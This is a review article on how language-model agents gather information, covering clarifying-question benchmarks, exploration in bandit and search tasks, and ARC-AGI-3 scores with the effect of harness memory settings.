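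Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulator, CalOp, for the main experiment. It selects a reaction to each message, such as rejecting a plan without explanation, at rates taken from the human replies. CalOp leaves out the correcting fact 48% of the time, close to the human rate, and about 1% of its answers are wrong or invented.

However, the comparison of CalOp with people used final plans, while the benchmark's main score uses first plans. In a separate test on 24 tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible 16 times with CalOp and 14 times with the default simulator. Since the default simulator led to more failures than people did, the 58% to 98% failure rates in the main experiment may be too high for agents that deal with real people. The human sessions still support the basic finding, because the first plan failed about five times as often when the agent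 had to ask for the facts as when it had them from the start.

### Knowing that something is missing, and knowing what

Agents might miss relevant facts because they don't suspect a gap, or because they suspect one but can't tell what would fill it. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, isolated the choice of question. They removed one necessary fact from problems in logic, planning and school mathematics, then had models pick the question that would supply it from a list. (Some of the planning problems needed no question, and the list included that option.)

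The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did well on the mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 91% of the word problems, but on only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. No other model reached 50% on logic or planning. Those problems listed about 40 options on average, so the models did much better than chance. But a simple program that searched the possibilities ten steps deep chose correctly on 99.8% of the logic problems and 94% of the planning problems.

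The models could often solve a problem when it was complete but not identify the missing fact when it was incomplete. GPT-4o correctly answered at least one complete version of each of the 1,150 logic problems, but picked the right question for only 27% of the incomplete ones. Lucky guesses could explain part of this gap, since the logic answers were only true or false and one success among several versions was enough.

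*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) extended this work to problems that lack several facts. Its 5,251 problems cover mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, and the models include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The paper describes each problem by a number $k$, the smallest number of facts guaranteed to settle the answer. For example, an unknown animal that can swim may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Finding out whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers always identifies it, so $k$ is 3. If the animal is a shark, the question about gills is enough.

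When researchers asked models how many facts a logic problem lacked, the models answered "none" only 0.6% of the time. This doesn't show that they can detect missing facts, because all of these problems lacked at least one, and a model that always assumed something was missing would have done just as well. The models were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

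The models were also poor at identifying the missing facts. None named exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only a little. They answered correctly when they received all the missing values, so the logic wasn't the difficulty.

Models often learned more of what they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns than when they asked them all at once. The animal example suggests why. If the agent learns that the animal has gills, it can stop, and if not, it can use that answer to choose its next question. But on some of the mathematics problems, models that could ask only one question at a time often stopped too early and guessed.

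An unhelpful first question did little harm if the second was useful. On logic problems with two or three missing facts, Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared runs in which the first question was useful with runs in which the first was not but the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of runs that gathered enough information differed by no more than 5 percentage points between the two groups. Models that took more turns tended to gather enough information more often, and this correlation rose from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 with three. Persistence may therefore help, but a correlation across so few models can't establish that.

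An agent can get the right facts and still give the wrong answer. In a version of Twenty Questions, researchers gave different models the same completed list of questions and answers and asked each to name the target. Some models did much better than others.

### Asking well and using the answer

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) assessed the quality of a player's questions separately from the player's use of the answers. In its game, Collaborative Battleship, a player called the Captain tries to sink four ships hidden on a 64-square board with as few shots as possible. Each turn, the Captain may fire or ask a yes-or-no question of a partner who can see the whole board, up to 40 shots and 15 questions. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had three models play Captain on the same boards.

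They measured each question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the Captain's uncertainty about the board:

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H_b(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p) - H_b(\varepsilon)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the true answer is yes, given everything the Captain has learned, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the partner answers wrongly, set at 0.1. $H_b$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with a given probability, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The best question has an even chance of a yes and gains 0.531 bits. A question with a 10% chance of a yes gains only about 0.21 bits, and one whose answer the Captain already knows gains nothing.

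This measures information about the board, whereas regret in Ask2Decide measures information about the decision. A twin can score well on information gain because learning vehicle 2's deadline reduces the agent's uncertainty about the day.

| Captain | Information per question (bits) | Questions per game | Questions that gained nothing | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 8.2 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
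| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 14.9 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.1 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 8.0 | 0.2% | 0.716 |

The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. GPT-5 asked better questions and aimed better than people did. The two weaker models used nearly all their questions and did worse than people on both measures.

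Grand and colleagues then paired the models with a program that calculates probabilities explicitly. The program draws a large sample of possible boards and gives more weight to those that fit the answers so far. The model proposes several questions, and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain. The program also chooses the shots, firing at the square most likely to contain a ship.

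| Targeting score | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Program picks the questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Program picks the shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Program picks both | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |

Better questions alone barely helped the two weak models. Llama-4-Scout's information per question nearly doubled to 0.469 bits, about the same as GPT-5's, but its score rose by only 0.026. Letting the program choose the shots raised the score by 0.318. The main weakness of these two models was therefore in using the answers to work out where the ships probably were.

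Other results show that the quality of a question matters little unless the player can use the answer. A program that asked no questions and always fired at the most likely square scored 0.614, about as well as people and far better than GPT-4o, which asked 14 questions. Better questions raised Llama-4-Scout's score by 0.056 when the program chose its shots, compared with 0.026 when it chose its own.

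Letting the program also decide when to ask and when to shoot raised the weak models' scores a little further. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, reports that with all three kinds of help, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%. Its win rate against unaided GPT-5 rose from 0% to 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. In the game Guess Who?, with 100 characters and eight questions, the approach raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 90% and Llama-4-Scout's from 30% to 72%.

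GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the program in Battleship, which suggests that it was already doing something about as good as the explicit calculation. Yet the newer GPT-6.1 Sol missed about half of the relevant facts in Ask2Decide, probably because it's harder there for the agent to see what it doesn't know. The Battleship prompt gives the size of the board and the number and lengths of the ships, so the player knows that only their positions are missing. In Ask2Decide, the records list a return time of 11:40 with no hint that it is out of date, so the agent has to suspect the entry before it can consider asking about it.

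Explicit calculation helps less with that problem. The Battleship program works because Grand and colleagues could write code that generates every kind of board the game allows, but nobody has a list of all the ways a delivery schedule might be wrong. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank an agent's possible questions, but it could rank only questions the agent had already thought of.

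## How well do agents explore on a limited budget of actions?

Sometimes an agent can learn what it needs to know only by trying things. Each attempt uses up part of its interaction budget, so the agent has to divide that budget between looking for something better (exploration) and using the best thing it has found so far (exploitation).

### Choosing between slot machines

The simplest version of this problem is the bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward whose average the agent doesn't know, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can in a fixed number of rounds.

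Suppose arm A has averaged 50 points over twenty rounds, and arm B gave 48 the only time the agent tried it. If the agent explores randomly, it will sometimes pick B by chance. If its exploration is directed, it will pick B because B's average is still uncertain after one try and could well be above 50. People use both kinds of exploration. Directed exploration is closer to choosing by the value of information, because it favors the arms the agent has most to learn about.

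Early language models explored poorly. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit tasks with a variety of prompts. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and outside software summarized its past results for it.

In May 2025 a comparison with people gave a more detailed picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, took two bandit tasks that psychologists had already run on people and gave them to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They then fitted the same formula to everyone's choices:

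$$P(\text{choose arm } k) = \frac{\exp\{\beta\,(Q_k + \phi S_k + \rho I_k)\}}{\sum_i \exp\{\beta\,(Q_i + \phi S_i + \rho I_i)\}}$$

Here $Q_k$ is the payoff the agent should expect from arm $k$ given its results so far, $S_k$ is how uncertain that estimate is, and $I_k$ is 1 for the arm it chose last time and 0 for the others. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more random the choices are. A positive $\phi$ means the agent favors uncertain arms, which is directed exploration, and a negative $\phi$ means it avoids them. The coefficient $\rho$ measures how strongly the agent tends to repeat its last choice.

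The first task had two arms with fixed average rewards and lasted ten rounds. Without reasoning, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 showed more random exploration and less directed exploration than people did. When prompted to think out loud, all three showed more directed exploration than before, and DeepSeek-V3 showed more than people did. OpenAI's o3-mini also showed more than people did when set to reason at length.

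The second task had four arms whose averages drifted over 300 rounds. The longer an agent leaves an arm alone, the more uncertain its average becomes, so a directed explorer would go back to check. The models showed almost no exploration of this kind. Reasoning raised $\phi$, but $\phi$ remained negative for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The models tended to settle on the best-looking arm by about round 50, as if the averages were fixed, and adjusted only later.

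In the changing task, people lost the fewest points relative to always choosing the best arm. Reasoning still helped the models a good deal, bringing Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 closer to the human level. These models improved their scores with hardly any directed exploration, so a respectable score is weak evidence that an agent seeks information.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how quickly each model's exploration declined in the stable task. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash explored for too long, with almost no decline, while o3-mini, a model from the same period, stopped exploring too soon.

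### Three searches with traps

A bandit task has only a few arms, so the agent can try them all, but many real searches have far more options than the budget allows. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, January 2026) introduces three such searches. The agent gets a fixed number of queries, and its score is the best value it finds divided by the best possible value. Each search contains a trap, a mediocre solution that is easy to find early.

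In HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve. It picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the curve's height there. In the main experiment, the curve has seven broad hills, none higher than 5, and one narrow peak with a height of 20. An agent can miss the peak if it keeps measuring around one of the broad hills.

In TreeSearch, the agent looks for the highest value in a branching tree of 772 nodes, and can query only nodes next to those it has already seen. Three of the six branches at the root are traps. A trap starts with a value of 2, gains 1 point per step for six steps, and then gains a point only every fourth step, for up to 40 steps. A good branch starts with a value of 1, but gains 4 points at every later step and reaches the maximum of 45 at the twelfth node. (Each branch also splits into five identical chains after its first node.)

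In MaxSatSearch, the agent turns each of 15 switches on or off and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions its setting satisfies. Eighty are copies of a single condition, which requires four particular switches to be set correctly. The other 40 don't involve those four switches, so an agent can make steady progress on them while learning nothing about the repeated condition, which is worth two thirds of the score.

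For comparison, the researchers wrote a program of a few lines for each search. The HillSearch program uses 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. The TreeSearch program picks nodes at random but favors those that follow high values. The MaxSatSearch program tries random settings for half the budget, then flips one switch at a time in the best of them.

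The table shows average scores with 36 queries.

| Model | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano, reasoning | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Short program | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

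The short programs beat every model on every search. GPT-5's 0.58 on TreeSearch is particularly poor, because an agent that picked one of the six branches at random and followed it until its queries ran out would average about 0.67. It would score 1 on a good branch and about 0.33 on a trap. An agent that looked two nodes into each branch, and followed the first one that rose by 4, would need at most 18 queries to reach the maximum. The instructions state that neighboring values never differ by more than 4, so the agent would know that no branch could rise faster.

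However, GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to minimal, so it could write a short reason before each query but didn't reason at length. Only the three smaller models in the table's "reasoning" rows did, and they scored lower with reasoning than without it in seven of the nine comparisons. This makes it less likely that reasoning alone would fix the problem, but it leaves open how GPT-5 would do with its full reasoning ability, or how models released since then would do.

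The comparison also slightly favors the programs, because the people who wrote them knew about the traps, although the instructions for HillSearch do warn that the curve may have many local peaks. The main results come from one version of each search, but Qwen2.5-7B, the model the researchers studied in most detail, also generally did worse than the programs on 50 random versions of each.

JafariRaviz and colleagues examined how Qwen2.5-7B failed. In HillSearch with 48 queries, it sampled the range for about six queries and used the rest near peaks it had already found. In TreeSearch, it entered a branch and followed it to the end, regardless of the values. In MaxSatSearch, it changed one or two switches at a time and sometimes repeated a setting it had already tried. Larger budgets helped Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 mini much less than they helped the programs.

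### Why several short runs beat one long run

The researchers then divided the 48 queries evenly among independent runs and kept the best result. They tried two runs of 24 queries each, three of 16, and four of 12.

| Model and search | One run | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, TreeSearch | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5, HillSearch | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5, MaxSatSearch | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
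| GPT-5 nano with reasoning, HillSearch | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Splitting the budget into separate runs usually helped, though GPT-5 did slightly worse on MaxSatSearch with three or four runs. The usual improvement is odd because splitting provably can't help an ideal searcher. One long run could query all the points the separate runs query, so its best result would be at least as good. It would also see all the earlier answers before choosing each query.

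The gain therefore shows that the models use long runs badly. In TreeSearch, an agent that follows the first branch it enters may lose 40 of its 48 queries to one trap. When the queries are split into four runs, a trap can use up only 12, which is exactly enough to reach the end of a good branch. Four random choices of branch would include at least one good branch 94% of the time, which fits GPT-5's score of 0.94. Restarting makes the model leave an unproductive branch, which it fails to do on its own.

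The same point holds for the chance of success. If $q(N)$ is the chance that one run succeeds with $N$ queries, then $p$ separate runs do better when

$$1 - \bigl(1 - q(N/p)\bigr)^p > q(N).$$

For example, if a model succeeds 30% of the time with 12 queries and only 50% of the time with 48, splitting the 48 queries into four independent runs gives it a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that when the success rate follows a power law and grows more slowly than the budget, splitting helps as long as success is rare enough. A gain from splitting is a convenient test because it shows that a searcher is wasting its budget, even if nobody knows the best search strategy.

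A model might also do badly on a long run because it loses track of its history. To test this, the researchers periodically replaced Qwen2.5-7B's history with a summary, which raised its HillSearch score from 0.33 to as much as 0.62. But the summary also pointed out unexplored parts of the range and prompted the model to consider whether it was stuck near a local peak, so the improvement may have come from that advice.

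### Testing again or trying something new

The answers in these three searches are exact, but real measurements are noisy. A high reading may come from a good candidate or from luck, so an agent can also use its budget badly by misjudging when to test the same candidate again and when to try another.

Karim and Keon (October 2026) studied this choice in *Explore or Confirm?*, using a simulated laboratory called Wellocate. The agent has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, each named by four letters. Each reading is off by about 7% on average, and roughly one order in seven fails. Only 7% of the candidates work. If the agent orders any other, the laboratory rejects the order and asks for a replacement. At the end the agent names one candidate, and the agent's score is that candidate's true value.

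The candidates' values come from a randomly generated table or from experiments on real proteins, with the names scrambled so that a model can't answer from memory. The next table covers the generated values, where the best candidate has a value of 8.76, and those for a protein called GB1, rescaled to the same maximum. The scripted rule tests small changes to its best candidate so far and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round.

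| | Re-tests, generated | Final pick, generated | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Three of the five models used most of their budget to re-test candidates. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. These models explore too little and query too much, because they keep making measurements of little value when more informative ones would use no more of the budget. Even when the readings were exact and a repeat could add no information, they re-tested at least half the time.

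Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake on the generated values. It explored about as well as the scripted rule but often chose its winner based on one lucky reading. GPT-6.1 Sol did best of the models on GB1, but its lead over the scripted rule is too small to be certain. The rule had some advantage because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests afterwards to give the best results.

They also tested what caused the excessive re-testing by giving the three models different kinds of help with the generated values. Neither a running summary of the readings nor a note on how the values were constructed changed the share of re-tests by more than five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three models. On GB1, it also closed most of the gap between the rule's final picks and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. These models apparently repeated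 tests because they couldn't come up with anything else worth trying, not out of caution, as the repeats alone might suggest. Most of the new names they did propose were rejected.

### Errors on a hidden map

All these comparisons measure agents against a rule or program, but an agent may have a good reason to depart from it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* by counting only moves that no sensible strategy would include.

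The agent walks around a grid that it can't see. In each cell it learns which directions are open and whether the cell contains a task. Some tasks can be done only after others, and the agent has to complete a final task, the goal, before it runs out of moves. It discovers these requirements only as it finds the tasks. If it finds a task that it can't do yet, it has to remember the place and return. The tasks have random names such as "B4KD", so the agent can't guess from the names which tasks must come first.

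At each step, what the agent has found so far determines where it could usefully go.

| Situation | Useful destinations |
|---|---|
| No known task is ready to complete | Any reachable cell it hasn't visited |
| The goal is ready | The goal |
| Other tasks are ready, and no unvisited cells remain | Any ready task |
| Other tasks are ready, and unvisited cells remain | Either |

A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. Such an error counts as an exploration error in the first situation, an exploitation error in the second and third, and both in the fourth.

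This isn't quite enough. If there are unvisited cells at both ends of a corridor, an agent could pace back and forth forever, and every step would bring it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore keep a second score for each stretch of moves in which the agent neither enters a new cell nor completes a task:

$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of separate loops in the agent's path, $e_t$ counts every crossing of a link between two cells after the second, and $n_t$ counts every visit to a cell after the second. When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises $S_t$ is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. The agent can therefore enter a dead end and back out without making an error, but entering it again is an error.

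The April 2026 results cover 13 models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Models that made fewer exploration errors succeeded more often, with an R² of 0.947 between success and the logarithm of the error rate. An R² of 1 would mean that one exactly predicts the other. For exploitation errors, the R² was only 0.006.

Success in this design depends on exploration because an agent has to find tasks before it can complete them. An agent that finds nothing also has few chances to make an exploitation error. The results therefore don't show that exploitation is easy or unimportant. Still, there is some evidence that better exploration causes agents to succeed more often. When the researchers added a sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritize exploration, it made fewer exploration errors and succeeded more often than with any of the three other prompts.

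The measure also misses agents that explore too much new ground, though it detects those that wander over old ground. It always counts entering an unvisited cell as progress, even if the goal is ready and the agent has no further use for the map.

The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both reached the goal in every run and explored to a similar extent in the first half. In the second half, Gemini explored more. In one example from the paper, each model is heading for the goal and can take either of two equally long paths. Gemini takes the one through cells it hasn't seen, while Opus stays on cells it has already seen.

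Opus took the known path, whereas an agent that wanted information for its own sake would have taken the unseen one, since looking required no extra moves. Either choice would reveal little about motives, because the unseen cells were no longer useful for the task and an agent that cared only about the goal could take either path. Opus also had a modest reason to prefer the known path, since an unseen one might be blocked. The example would be more informative with a count of how often each model chose the known path when the two were equal.

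### Keeping track of what they find

Park and colleagues also changed the harness to keep notes for the agent, listing the cells it had visited, the ones it could visit next and the tasks that were ready. All of this was already in the agent's history. With the notes, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 52% to 89%, and both made far fewer errors of either kind. Much of the apparently poor exploration was therefore due to the agents failing to keep track of information they already had.

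Newer models still benefit from such notes. In *MNIST-PRO* (August 2026), a benchmark in which agents move around a hidden image, replacing a written description with a grid map cut the share of Gemini 3.6 Flash's moves that revisited places it had already seen from 16% to 6%. The models also differ widely. Claude Fable 5 searched thoroughly with few revisits, while on the harder level 46% of GPT-5.6 Terra's moves were revisits even with the map.

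*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024; published 2025) separated the choice of what to try from the use of the results. In its first task, Feature World, the agent looks for an object that earns a reward, without being told which feature, such as being blue, the reward depends on. It gets as many tries as a perfect searcher would need in the worst case. Of the 2025 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both Gemini 2.5 models succeeded as often as the perfect searcher, or almost as often. When the reward depended on two features together, most models did much worse, although Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to perfect.

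Their second task, Alchemy, requires the agent to build up knowledge. It uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones, and the rules for what each potion does stay the same for ten trials. An agent that learns the rules in the early trials should score more in the later ones. Without help, none of the four models tested improved significantly over the ten trials. (Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had less room to improve, because it learned enough to do well in the first trial.)

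Three of the four models improved when the researchers had them write a summary after each trial; o4-mini did not. The models had seen the same events in both conditions, so without the summaries they must have been failing to use what they had seen. Each condition had only ten runs.

In another test, the rules changed without warning after the tenth trial. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered if they had summaries and some hints about how the game works. Without either, their scores collapsed and didn't recover. Models had similar trouble with drifting bandits, where they also held on to outdated conclusions.

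Summaries helped a lot in Alchemy and on the hidden map, where agents lost track of what they had already learned, but made almost no difference in Wellocate, where agents lacked ideas for what to try next.

### Artificial tasks and real ones

Researchers use artificial tasks because they know the answers to them. They can calculate what a perfect searcher would do in Feature World, and they know which branch in TreeSearch is a trap. In ordinary work, nobody can tell how good the solutions an agent never tried would have been.

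However, these tasks remove most of the knowledge that a language model would normally use to decide where to look. Park and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the random names in their tasks with the steps of a pasta recipe. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, and it made fewer exploration errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate stayed at 25%, and it made more exploration errors. These figures are rough because each condition had only 20 runs, but they suggest that a model's results on meaningless symbols may not predict its results on meaningful ones.

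Harris and Slivkins (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a different angle in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* The models they tested were worse than a simple linear regression at picking the best option from past results. But when there were many options with meaningful descriptions, the models were useful for suggesting which to try. They can't do this in a search like HillSearch, where every point is just a number.

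More realistic tests also find large differences between agents. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tested six agents on finding specific items on websites with increasing numbers of distracting items. Two agents that operate a computer directly, from Anthropic and OpenAI, lost about 10% of their original success at finding the target, while the other four lost 26% to 49%. Part of this skill is knowing how to use a website's labels, menus and filters.

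In most of these tasks, the agent also gets the rules in advance, unlike in the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The models hadn't trained on the tasks, although Karim and Keon released Wellocate partly so that others could use it for training.

HillSearch, TreeSearch, MaxSatSearch and Wellocate give no credit for unused queries. An agent that finds the best node in TreeSearch after 18 of its 36 queries gets the same score whether it stops there or uses the rest. These tasks therefore show how an agent chooses between queries, but not whether it would stop early to save some.

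## Can agents work out the rules of an unfamiliar game?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Unlike TreeSearch or Wellocate, these games penalize exploration, because extra actions lower the score. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning, released the games in March 2026 and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

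The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't help. In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a target pattern. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows the player roughly how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

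Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed at first sight. So when it reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored only 48% on the 25 public games.

### What an action costs

The score for a completed level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

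Here $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. A level the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The foundation stops an agent that uses five times the baseline number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 0.04.

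Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, and an agent that completes only the first three can't score more than 6/15, or 40%. The overall score is the average across games.

This score penalizes both aimless exploration and acting too early on a wrong theory. Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions and a player who knew the rules could finish in 12. An agent that learns the rules from 8 well-chosen actions and then finishes in 12 more scores 1. An agent that takes 28 random actions before it understands the level scores 0.25. Acting on a wrong theory can lower the score just as much, because those actions count too. An agent that never gives up its wrong theory fails the level and can't reach the later ones.

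The people who set the baseline were also seeing the games for the first time, so the baseline includes the actions they used to explore. An agent loses points only if it takes more actions than they did, counting both exploration and play.

The models are told in a short prompt that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win, but not how the foundation will score them. A high score therefore shows that a model used few actions, but not that it considered whether each one was worth taking.

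### From under 1% to 100%

The next table gives results on the 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models and doesn't publish. Until September 2026 the foundation reported one official score per model, from a minimal harness of the kind it now calls Standard. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The newer Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long tasks, such as preserving the model's private reasoning from one request to the next.

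| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | Official, minimal |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official, minimal |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Official, minimal |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Official, minimal |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official, minimal |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
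| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model and doesn't name the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the Provider Adapter. If the other two models also used that harness, their scores should be compared with Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%.

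Developers' own comparisons can mislead for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for Astra, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, but discloses only in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness. Astra's comparable score, on the Standard harness, is 62.7%, still about twice that of Opus 5.

Smaller models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%.

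### How two models failed in the spring

The foundation records every run, so researchers can follow a model's reasoning as it plays. In May, ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, for which its staff reviewed 160 runs by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written solution to the game, and a person checked the findings.

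Most often, the models identified what an action did but not its purpose in the game. In cd82, the painting game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never combined these actions into a plan to turn the container and then dip it. More exploration would hardly have helped, since the model already had the information it needed.

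The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. It then used its actions to test things that would matter in Breakout.

Winning a level sometimes reinforced an agent's mistaken theory of the game. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still won in 37 actions. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus 4.7 kept its theory and never recovered.

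ARC Prize contrasts Opus 4.7's "wrong compression" with GPT-5.5's "failure to compress". Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it confidently, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to think of the right idea but less likely to act on it. In ar25, a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

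The comparison is slightly uneven because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal tests, so the foundation reran it in a mode designed to make it describe its thinking. The official score comes from the normal tests.

### Poor exploration or poor memory?

Some of these failures may simply have happened because the models could not see their earlier reasoning. OpenAI researchers investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low score found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. This might also explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening settled questions.

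The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 pictures. On a long level, the model lost the evidence from its early experiments.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the researchers kept the model's reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes older history instead of deleting it. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text. The model was the same, so the whole gain came from the harness. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and its figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

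The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3%, scored on the public games, with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. The two sets differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which is harder. Its March paper describes the public games as easier, while its current testing policy describes them as harder.

François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair, provided that testers report them and their cost. He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. An experiment from before the launch shows why. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness supplied a strategy that happened to fit some games, and the model couldn't find one for the rest by itself.

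The September tests of GPT-6 Astra measured the effect of memory more fully. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the model's score at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
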